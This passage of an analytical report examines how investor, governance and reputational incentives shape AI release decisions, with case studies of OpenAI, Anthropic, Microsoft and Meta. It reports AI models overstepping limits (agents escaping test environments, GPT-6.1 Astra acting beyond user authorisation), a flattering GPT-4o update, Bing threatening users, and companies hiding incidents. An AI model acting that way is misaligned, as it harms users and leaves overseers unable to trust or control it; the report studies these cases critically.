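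Some evidence suggests that professionals did try to price risk. In June, PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private companies, scored Anthropic on its future supply of chips and its governance, and said the governance score could fall from 8.0 to 5.5 depending on the prospectus. According to 24 Chasa, by late October some investors had cut their estimate of Anthropic's value from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week. They worried that spending on AI might not pay off, so the cut is evidence of concern about returns, not incidents.

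Investors have no financial reason to mark down Anthropic's shares for the risk that AI kills everyone, however likely it is, because buying something else wouldn't protect them. As thezvi observes, Anthropic's shares and its bonds would perform identically in that case. The market therefore can't be expected to discourage the gravest risk in the prospectus.

Investors may also have treated the 93 pages as legal routine. Jay Ritter, who studies listings at the University of Florida, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common. A company is harder to sue over a danger it has disclosed, so its lawyers have good reason to include such dangers in the filing. According to Gizmodo, SpaceX's prospectus listed "reputational damage" as a possible result of Grok's ability to create exploitative images, although the scandal over such images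 had happened months before.

Legal routine can't explain everything, since SpaceX also had lawyers and needed 38 pages. Wang and Soni found few if any earlier companies that had warned of human extinction. Still, warnings without probabilities or amounts are hard to use, because even a fund manager who believed them all would not know whether they justified paying $82 instead of $83.

The most likely answer combines these explanations. Professional investors studied growth, chips and control of the company, and gave the safety warnings little attention because they could do little with them. This was probably reasonable for someone buying a few shares, but it means executives get almost no guidance from the share price about a particular launch. Unlike a weak sales forecast, a decision that wasted $1.2 billion of the company's expected value would be invisible in the day's trading.

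Anthropic also says in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident, according to CBS News. Without insurers, nobody outside the company has to put a price on its precautions before a launch.

### OpenAI's postponed listing

According to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*, the law firms Cooley and Wachtell were working on OpenAI's public offering by September 2026. OpenAI later ruled out listing that year and aimed for 2027, citing safety.

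A sound argument supports that reason, because Stein's model implies that a listing can strengthen the temptation to chase visible results. Companies with containment problems might well prefer to fix them before having to explain a slow quarter to thousands of shareholders. The company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, a costly decision that fits this explanation.

OpenAI's finances would also have justified delaying a public offering. It was losing more money than Anthropic, its revenue had stopped growing, and private investors were resisting a valuation of $1.25 trillion. An offering would have tested that valuation publicly, shortly after its closest rival had raised $81 billion from the same pool of buyers. OpenAI would also have had to describe the Hugging Face break-in and the lawsuits in a document it is legally liable for. Its audited accounts for 2025 became public only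 because a journalist obtained them.

OpenAI could have had more than one of these motives. Postponing still left it dependent on investors, because it needed private money, and a few large funds that can refuse to invest may put more pressure on a chief executive than many small shareholders. If safety was the main reason for postponing, OpenAI should be willing to do so again in 2027 if its agents still escape their test environments, even if sales are strong and buyers are eager.

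### Investors with different interests

A pension fund that owns shares in every developer loses less than the company does when customers move to a rival. In the second section's example, the company gains $1 billion from an early release. If $0.6 billion of that comes from rivals, only the remaining $0.4 billion counts for a fund that owns the same percentage of every developer. If rivals would pick up half of the $30 billion in lost trust, the expected loss that matters to the fund is 4 per cent of $15 billion, or $0.6 billion, and the fund should want the company to wait. If rivals would pick up four-fifths, the expected loss is $0.24 billion and the fund should favour the early release.

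According to The New Republic, AI shares accounted for nearly three-quarters of the S&P 500's gains in 2026. A retirement fund that tracks the index therefore has a strong interest in preventing incidents that cause distrust of the whole industry. It may also own some of the companies that a hacked or careless model would harm. But an index fund can't threaten to sell, and few funds examine a developer's safety tests.

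The companies that supply computing power have more complicated interests. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other suppliers agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares when it listed. They also earn money from its contracts, and Google sells competing models. A delay hurts a supplier less than it hurts Anthropic, because Anthropic must often pay for capacity it leaves idle. Over ten years, though, a supplier wants Anthropic to keep buying more. Amazon and Google also resold the models that brought in 47 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, so an incident could affect their own customers.

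These suppliers may be less patient investors than their contracts, which run into the 2030s, suggest. Rzeczpospolita reports that the shares they bought in November carry no lock-up agreement with the banks that managed the listing. US securities law normally makes buyers of unregistered shares like these wait only about six months before reselling them to the public. The shares also have no votes while the suppliers hold them.

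Early backers have usually made their money already. A venture fund typically has to return cash to its investors within about ten years, and after a listing it may want a high price only for long enough to sell. Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter invested early in Anthropic, told a conference three days before trading began that the listing was one of the best ways to invest in AI applications. He may have believed it, but he also had shares that would gain from demand. An early backer who plans to sell in six months will care little about an incident that surfaces in a year, unless buyers expect it.

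Lenders receive the same interest whether or not a launch succeeds, but they could lose heavily if an incident ruined the company, which should make them cautious. They would also worry about a delay that left Anthropic unable to pay its suppliers, and thezvi notes that its bonds are already rated one notch below investment grade.

### Trusts, foundations and founders' votes

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty protects directors who delay a profitable model but does little to make them delay one, because Delaware law lets only shareholders with a minimum holding sue to enforce it. The fraud victims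 in the first section's example could not sue under this duty.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a further check. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and they can elect and remove a majority of the board. But they don't decide on releases themselves, and a director who learns of a faulty model after launch can only deal with the consequences. thezvi thinks the trust is a good governance body but not one designed for AI safety, and adds that the founders and staff together can overrule it.

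The seven founders also control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters through a single special share. No hostile investor can remove them for missing a sales target, which weakens one of the pressures in Stein's model. But their wealth still depends on the share price, so a founder who wants to sell in May has just as much reason to favour an early launch. Concentrated control also makes a founder's misjudgement harder to correct.

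The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI. When the company reorganised in October 2025, the foundation kept about 26 per cent of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the business's directors. OpenAI also agreed with the attorney general of California that on safety questions its directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. On paper, this is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance interests.

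When OpenAI reorganised, its foundation and its business had almost the same directors. The foundation's wealth is also largely in OpenAI shares, so a fall in their price would reduce what it can give away. OpenAI's history gives further reason to doubt how much formal powers matter in practice. In November 2023 its non-profit board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid. Almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. The directors had the legal right to remove him, but the company depended on staff and investors they didn't control.

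### When a restriction costs money

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a restrictive policy can also be expensive. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. By June the Pentagon claimed to have moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models, according to Fortune (2026).

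The direct loss was small. Anthropic's 2025 Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, about 0.6 per cent of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The designation threatened more than that, because military contractors might also drop Anthropic's models. Investors still valued the company at $965 billion in May, up from $380 billion shortly before the dispute became public, though growth on that scale could hide a considerable loss of business.

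When Anthropic refused to accept all lawful uses of Claude, it lost the confidence of officials who wanted a supplier that would. The refusal may have won it trust elsewhere, and within days Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. A developer that expects officials to punish its restrictions will take that into account when it considers adding another, and it can estimate the value of a lost government contract much more easily than the value of the trust it would gain from everyone else.

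## What do actual release decisions show?

Shares, careers and funding give people at an AI developer reasons to hurry releases, but executives can resist that pressure. Since 2022, executives have launched some models despite warnings and held others back. The table compares ten of the best-known decisions, including OpenAI's training pauses, which delay later models.

| Date and case | What the company knew | What pressed for speed | What it chose | What followed |
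|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022: Anthropic's first Claude | A release might speed up competition | Little, since no rival had a popular chatbot yet | Kept it for research | ChatGPT came first; Claude followed in March 2023 |
| February 2023: Microsoft's Bing chatbot | Early users' complaints, a warning from OpenAI | A chance to win searches from Google | Launched it to a waiting list | Threats to users, then limits on long chats |
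| May 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o | Results of about a week of safety tests | A launch date one day before a Google event | Launched on that date | Complaints from staff, a lawsuit the next year |
| April 2025: GPT-4o update | Good scores, some testers' unease | High ratings from trial users | Launched it to everyone | Withdrawal within days, new procedures |
| April 2026: Claude Mythos Preview | Strong ability to find and exploit software flaws | Demand from customers | Let only selected organisations use it | Release of Mythos 5 in June |
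| August and September 2026: OpenAI's training pauses | Its agents had got round restrictions | Competition with Anthropic and others | Stopped some training | Training resumed with tighter controls |
| September 2026: GPT-6 Astra | "Critical" cybersecurity capability | Rivals' faster launches | Began with selected customers and limited cyber uses | A surge in sales |
| September 2026: Meta's Muse | Safety and security concerns, according to Meta | Competition from stronger models | Delayed a model | Mark Zuckerberg cited the delay in a debate about slowing AI |
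| September 2026: GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse results than its predecessor on honesty and obedience | An October launch plan | Withheld it | A cheaper model the next day, a successor in November |
| November 2026: GPT-6.2 Astra | "Critical" cyber capability, "High" ability to speed up AI research | A funding round, Anthropic's coming listing | Released it with more monitoring | A mixed reception and flat revenue |

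### Hurried launches

Microsoft's Bing chatbot ran on an OpenAI model. In late 2022, people who tried an early version in India complained that it was rude. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft against launching the chatbot without more training. Microsoft still launched it on 7 February 2023. Within days the chatbot had threatened some users and told a *New York Times* journalist that it loved him.

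On 17 February, Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges because the chatbot behaved worst in long ones. In March it announced that Bing had passed 100 million daily users. An executive who looked only at that number could reasonably have concluded that hurrying had not harmed Microsoft.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. *The Washington Post* reported that staff had squeezed the safety tests into about a week, and that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams. If the company did plan the party first, its executives probably didn't expect the tests to change the date, though longer tests might have led to the same decision.

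In August 2025 the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, and their complaint cited the shortened tests. OpenAI denies responsibility. The lawsuit came 15 months after GPT-4o launched, long after the people behind the model had received credit for it.

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had shortened its safety tests. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) reports that testing time fell from months to days. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and one called this "reckless". OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that automated tests had sped up the work.

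That explanation is plausible, since a program can run thousands of questions through a model overnight. But automated tests cover only the kinds of question somebody has thought of, and one person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

The newspaper also reported that OpenAI sometimes tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that outside testers of its o3 model received both early versions and the final launch candidates. A tester who has the final version for only a few days still has little time to investigate any strange behavior.

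### The flattering GPT-4o update

Two weeks after the report on shorter tests, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how this happened.

OpenAI refines its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to sample requests, several reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined several changes, each of which had looked useful on its own. One added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

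Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good. The company then gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. Expert testers also talked to the model, and some felt that its behaviour was "slightly" off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported flattery.

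OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but the company's launch procedure had no test for it. The tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and false statements, but mainly used those results to track progress.

The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because a few experts felt uneasy. It launched the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

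The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and users rate the model highly. It added tests for flattery and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It also said it would announce small updates and explain their known limitations.

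OpenAI's account mentions neither a rival nor a deadline. The damage appeared within a weekend, so a plan to sell shares or change jobs before it arrived can't explain the decision. The problem seems to have been how OpenAI measured the model. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the release, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A company that judges a model by the first few days' ratings will underweight later harm even if its executives are patient and keep all their shares.

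The launch looks more reasonable without hindsight. The testers' unease was vague, and nobody has published how often they felt the same about updates that turned out well. But OpenAI could easily have kept the trial small for another week or two. Instead it gave the update to everyone on a service that, by its own count, 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's ability to withdraw the update quickly limited the damage, but it may also have made the launch seem safer than it was.

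### Models that developers held back

Anthropic says it had a working version of Claude in 2022 but kept it for research because a release might have sped up competition in AI. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March, by which time it thought the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. Anthropic was a small company and may also have lacked the staff or computing power to serve many customers. It did not announce the decision at the time, so immediate publicity is an unlikely motive, though it has benefited from telling the story since.

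In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Its partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, could use it to repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. Most victims of an attack would have had no dealings with Anthropic, and evidence from other industries suggests that companies lose little trust when they harm such people. The restriction is therefore some evidence that Anthropic cared about more than its reputation with customers. However, it may also have served Anthropic's commercial interests, since several partners were its suppliers, shareholders or customers, and a limited release saves computing power and advertises how capable the model is.

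OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra for similar reasons in September. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model went first to selected customers, while OpenAI was releasing models more slowly than its rivals and trying to recover from the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model was trained to refuse more kinds of requests from users the company had flagged as high-risk. These restrictions cost much less than a delay because OpenAI could still sell most of the model's capabilities while withholding those most likely to cause an incident.

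Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September 2026 that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He said this while suggesting that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. The concerns may have been sincere, but the delay also supported his argument that companies can manage the risk themselves.

OpenAI also paused training. In August it stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) reports that in late September OpenAI paused training on its most capable models after an agent used a gap in its internet restrictions to question a public chatbot. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that by mid-November OpenAI had only recently resumed training, after cutting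 off the models' internet access.

*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason to doubt that such pauses matter much. If OpenAI can train most of an improved model in about a week, it can soon make up the lost time. But if rivals can work equally fast, a two-week pause gives them time to produce improved models too.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

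OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September it announced that it would not release the model, because it did not reliably stay within what users had authorised or tell them accurately what it had done. PYMNTS, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* report, adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it followed people's intentions. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the model sometimes continued tasks without checking with the user, and used outside tools and services when doing so could be risky.

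Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that developers have to keep models within limits while avoiding what she called "laziness". A model that asks for permission at every obstacle is of little use, but one that never gives up may find a way around a restriction. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less often than earlier models, and this persistence may have caused both its main improvement and one of its faults.

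OpenAI's own interest could explain the decision. The faults would have endangered customers who gave the model access to their files and accounts. Twenty-five days earlier, OpenAI had promoted GPT-6 Astra as better than an older model at respecting boundaries, and a successor that reversed this improvement would have undermined the claim. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compares the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and finds it peculiar that anyone debates whether to release it.

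OpenAI may also have lost little by withholding the model. GPT-6 Astra remained on sale, so the company gave up only the new model's improvement over Astra. Digital Trends reported that OpenAI also hoped to build later models from the same base. The day after the announcement, OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol, which it advertised as "near-Astra intelligence" at one-fifth of Astra's price. A sceptic can therefore argue that OpenAI won praise for caution while still giving customers something new.

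GPT-6.1 Sol is only a partial replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI receives a fifth as much for the same amount of text. Whether Sol had the same faults matters more than its price. If it passed the tests that Astra failed, releasing it was consistent with withholding Astra. If it failed them too, the sceptics are right that withholding Astra was mostly for show.

The timing also fits both readings. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the announcement came just before OpenAI's developer conference. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, and a Senate subcommittee was holding a hearing on rogue agents that week. News of a cautious decision would have helped OpenAI politically, but a company planning an October launch would have had to decide around then anyway.

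An invented estimate illustrates how little OpenAI may have lost by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. Suppose the model would have added 5 per cent to OpenAI's annualized revenue of about $50 billion, or $2.5 billion a year. Its successor appeared 50 days after the announcement, so OpenAI lost at most about $0.34 billion in sales. If releasing the model carried a 4 per cent chance of an incident that outsiders would trace to OpenAI, withholding it was worthwhile if the incident would cost more than $8.6 billion in lost trust, or 0.7 per cent of the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking. If the model would have added 20 per cent to revenue, the threshold would be $34 billion, or 2.7 per cent of that valuation.

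The true cost could be higher, because OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing, which a better model in October might have prevented. Even so, OpenAI probably didn't need much concern for its reputation to justify the decision.

Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed the decision in comments to the Science Media Centre, but argued that such choices shouldn't depend on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield was more doubtful and said that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less changes.

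The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. OpenAI rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for its ability to speed up AI development, the first time one of its public models had received that second rating, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. Bloomberg notes that OpenAI was raising money at the time and that Anthropic's listing was days away.

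The next day Altman called for "more caution, not less" and criticised the industry's race, TheWrap reports. That view is consistent with releasing the model if OpenAI had fixed the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. Results for both models on the same honesty and obedience tests would be much better evidence of a fix than anything he said.

### Rules that depend on rivals

Safety frameworks should make it harder to give in to pressure before a launch, but developers can rewrite them. OpenAI added its exception for rivals' releases in April 2025, four days after the report on shorter tests. It reasoned that a rival's poorly protected model could raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. For example, making fraud harder on ChatGPT prevents little of it if fraudsters can use an equally good model with weaker safeguards.

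The exception doesn't have to lead to repeated reductions in safeguards. OpenAI must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, so a rival with the same rule couldn't use OpenAI's reduction to justify a further one. But if a third developer with no such rule kept lowering its safeguards, the other two could lower theirs too while staying slightly safer.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that in the same revision OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said it would address them through its rules for users, such as limits on political campaigning, and by monitoring for misuse. The flattering update began to reach users nine days after the revision. Like disinformation, flattery can harm people through ordinary conversation, and the framework's remaining categories of severe harm barely covered such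 harm.

Anthropic's policy had included an exception based on rivals' conduct since October 2024. It applied even if a rival was only about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, whereas OpenAI's exception requires an actual release by a rival. Anthropic promised that if it used the exception, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

In its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It no longer expected to pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *Time* that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone if it stopped training models while competitors went ahead. The company argued that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

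This argument is strongest for training a model that Anthropic would use mainly to study safety. It is weaker for selling one, because another dangerous model on the market can add to the harm even if rivals sell others. The policy also lets Anthropic judge for itself whether its lead is large enough. But Anthropic later postponed pre-training for its next model under the same policy, so a weaker written commitment doesn't always lead to a faster decision.

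Anthropic had also dropped a more specific promise. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in 2023 the company promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, including tests that would give early warning, before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level safeguards without having published those tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic did have general thresholds for the fourth level and said Opus 4 hadn't reached them.

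It is reasonable for a company to change a policy that turns out to be impractical. But a promise restrains a company only if breaking or changing it would hurt the company. If few customers notice the change, concern for its reputation gives a developer little reason to keep its promise, and the developer is most likely to drop it when keeping it becomes expensive.

### Evaluators inside the companies

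Outsiders working inside AI companies could check whether the developers follow their policies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic with the same kind of access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The table compares what the two companies had arranged by late November.

| Company and evaluator | Size or length | Main task | Main limits |
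|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Six people | Examine risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Check whether models secretly work against their developers | OpenAI chooses which staff they may speak to |
| OpenAI: METR | Terms partly unsettled | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
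| OpenAI: Transluce | Six weeks | Review OpenAI's own tests of how models behave | No publishing of results about internal-only models |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | No end date announced | Study what happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic came closer to its promise. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that METR's staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question these publicly without revealing the redacted material. For METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered several companies, the participants had to approve any non-public information before METR disclosed it.

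Other evaluators have less freedom at Anthropic. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Reuters also reported that both companies, fearing the loss of trade secrets, had sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish. Six people may also be too few. The security consultant Jacob Krell argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they would spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of internal material.

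OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions for the planned work, including whether training encourages models to undermine human control and whether anyone could detect this from the models' reasoning.

But evaluators have less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complained that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an unapproved employee contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects its relationships with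 evaluators to deepen.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that Apollo can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so. OpenAI also agreed not to request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but considers Altman's promise unmet, partly because none of the projects involves checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made similar criticisms.

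For outside reviewers, having enough time matters as much as having permission. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR staff and a researcher from another organisation spent a total of six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's.

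Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Transluce plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for the public. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot that covers only the tests themselves, and even an excellent test may not influence a chief executive who has a launch date to meet.

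### Which explanation fits best?

Four explanations could account for these decisions, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | Expected pattern | A case that fits | A case that fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives underweight later losses | They release despite warnings, especially when a date or rival presses | GPT-4o in 2024 | GPT-6.1 Astra |
| They weigh the company's losses correctly | They wait when customers are at risk or waiting is cheap | GPT-6.1 Astra | The GPT-4o update, if a longer trial was cheap |
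| They learn from incidents | They become more careful afterwards and stay that way | The new procedure after the GPT-4o update | Claude in 2022 |
| They want publicity | They announce cheap delays when attention is useful | GPT-6.1 Astra, if GPT-6.1 Sol had the same faults | Claude in 2022 |

OpenAI's history offers the best comparison because largely the same leadership made release decisions before and after serious trouble. In April 2025 OpenAI launched an update despite testers' unease, then promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch. In September 2026 it blocked a launch for that reason. OpenAI seems to have learned from the first case, but the evidence was also stronger in the second, when testers had poor test results rather than just a vague feeling. OpenAI has not shown that it will keep its promise to stop a launch because of a tester's impression when the scores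 are good.

More scrutiny would also make OpenAI more careful, even if the company had always weighed reputational harm correctly and nobody there had learned anything. After the summer of 2026, journalists, senators and customers were looking for agents that exceeded their instructions, so an incident was more likely to become public and to do the company more harm. If OpenAI is still as careful after a year without bad news, learning is the better explanation.

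Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview before that summer's incidents became public, so those incidents can't explain its caution. Giving reputational harm the right weight could explain it, and so could a desire for publicity, because the restriction protected important business partners and attracted attention. If Anthropic gave up profitable sales to people whose misuse would probably never have become public, that would suggest a third motive, concern for society.

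A more decisive case would be a company that accepted a costly delay, without announcing it, because of a fault that threatened only outsiders. Executives concerned only with the company's reputation would release the model, so neither reputation nor publicity would be a good explanation for an unannounced delay. Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 comes closest, but outsiders know of it only from Anthropic and can't check what the delay cost.

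### The decisions nobody hears about

The known cases are a biased sample, because journalists rarely report a hurried launch that goes well. OpenAI released o3 within days of the report on shorter tests, and no scandal followed comparable to the one over the flattering update. Unannounced delays are even harder to see. If testers find a fault and repairing it takes three weeks, outsiders may never learn that the company had planned an earlier release.

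An invented example shows how this can mislead. Suppose developers make 100 launches, 40 after hurried tests and 60 after thorough ones. One in ten hurried launches leads to a public incident, and one in twenty thorough ones does. Newspapers report all seven incidents, four of which followed hurried tests. Readers would learn that most incidents followed hurried tests, but not that 36 hurried launches caused no public incident. They also couldn't tell whether the four incidents harmed the companies more than launching early helped them across all 40 launches.

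The public record of cautious decisions is biased in a different way, because a developer can announce a delay that improves its image and keep quiet about one that would reveal an embarrassing fault or disappoint investors.

Developers could reduce both biases by keeping a record of every launch, written before they know how it turns out. The record would list each planned release date, any changes to that date and the reasons for them, and the testers' recommendations. Transluce could ask OpenAI for such records in its planned study. If OpenAI chose which models' records to share, the same problem would return.

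## Does fear for reputation make developers careful or secretive?

A company can protect its reputation by preventing an incident or by hiding it. In the second section's model, more testing lowers p, the chance of an incident, and secrecy lowers q, the chance that outsiders discover the incident and trace it to the company. Both reduce the company's expected loss, pqL, but secrecy doesn't reduce the harm to the people the incident affects.

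### When secrecy is cheaper than testing

In the worked example, p is 5 per cent, q is 0.8 and the lost trust, L, is $30 billion. The expected loss of $1.2 billion is larger than the $1 billion gain from an early release, so the company should wait. Suppose the company could lower q to 0.3 by spending $20 million on secrecy, for instance on stricter confidentiality agreements and lawyers who vet internal reports. Its expected loss would fall to 0.05 × 0.3 × $30 billion, or $0.45 billion. Even after paying for the secrecy, the company would do better to release early, although society's expected harm would still be $3 billion.

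Hiding an incident may also make the loss larger if the truth comes out. With q at 0.3, the company should go back to waiting if exposure would cost it more than about $65 billion, over twice the loss from the incident alone. The accounting frauds suggest that dishonesty can be that expensive, but executives who feel sure nobody will find out have no reason to worry.

A developer can keep q low without lying. AI agents tested before release leave far more transcripts of their actions than staff can read, and a developer that never searches them can truthfully say it knows of no incidents.

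### Why companies might disclose bad news

In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why a company might reveal bad news voluntarily. They assumed that a seller knows its product's quality, can prove it at no cost, and may stay silent but can't lie.

Suppose five developers had 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 serious incidents last year. If all of them stay silent, customers assume each had the average, 2. The developers with 0 and 1 therefore gain by publishing their records. Customers then assume an average of 3 for the rest, so the developer with 2 publishes. The assumed average then rises to 3.5, so the developer with 3 publishes. Only the developer with 4 incidents is still silent, and customers can work out its number.

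Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that this reasoning fails when outsiders don't know whether a company has anything to disclose. A company with bad news can then keep quiet and pass for one with no news.

For example, suppose one developer in ten has had an incident that would cost it $30 billion in trust if it became known, and every such developer hides it. Customers who understand this will lower their valuation of each silent developer by a tenth of $30 billion, or $3 billion. A developer with an incident therefore loses $3 billion by staying silent and $30 billion by disclosing it. The developers without incidents also lose $3 billion each, so they would benefit from a rule that made everyone report.

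An AI developer with a clean record can't easily prove it. It would have to show that no agent did anything wrong in any test, including tests whose transcripts nobody has read. Evaluators with access to the transcripts could vouch only for the ones they had time to examine.

Since the summer of 2026, customers have had more reason to suspect that a silent developer is hiding something. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI all reported model misbehavior months after it happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. But even if customers thought half of the silent developers were hiding something, silence would cost $15 billion, half as much as confessing. A developer has a stronger reason to confess if it expects somebody else to reveal the incident first.

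### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

The robotaxi company Cruise, which General Motors controlled, held back facts that others were bound to discover. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The driverless car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

Cruise staff knew about the dragging when they met regulators the next day, but they didn't mention it. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, they played a video without explaining what it showed, and a poor internet connection interrupted some of the showings. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing unsafe cars and misrepresentation. The chief executive resigned in November, and Cruise dismissed about a quarter of its staff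 in December.

In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency over incomplete crash reports and $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis that December.

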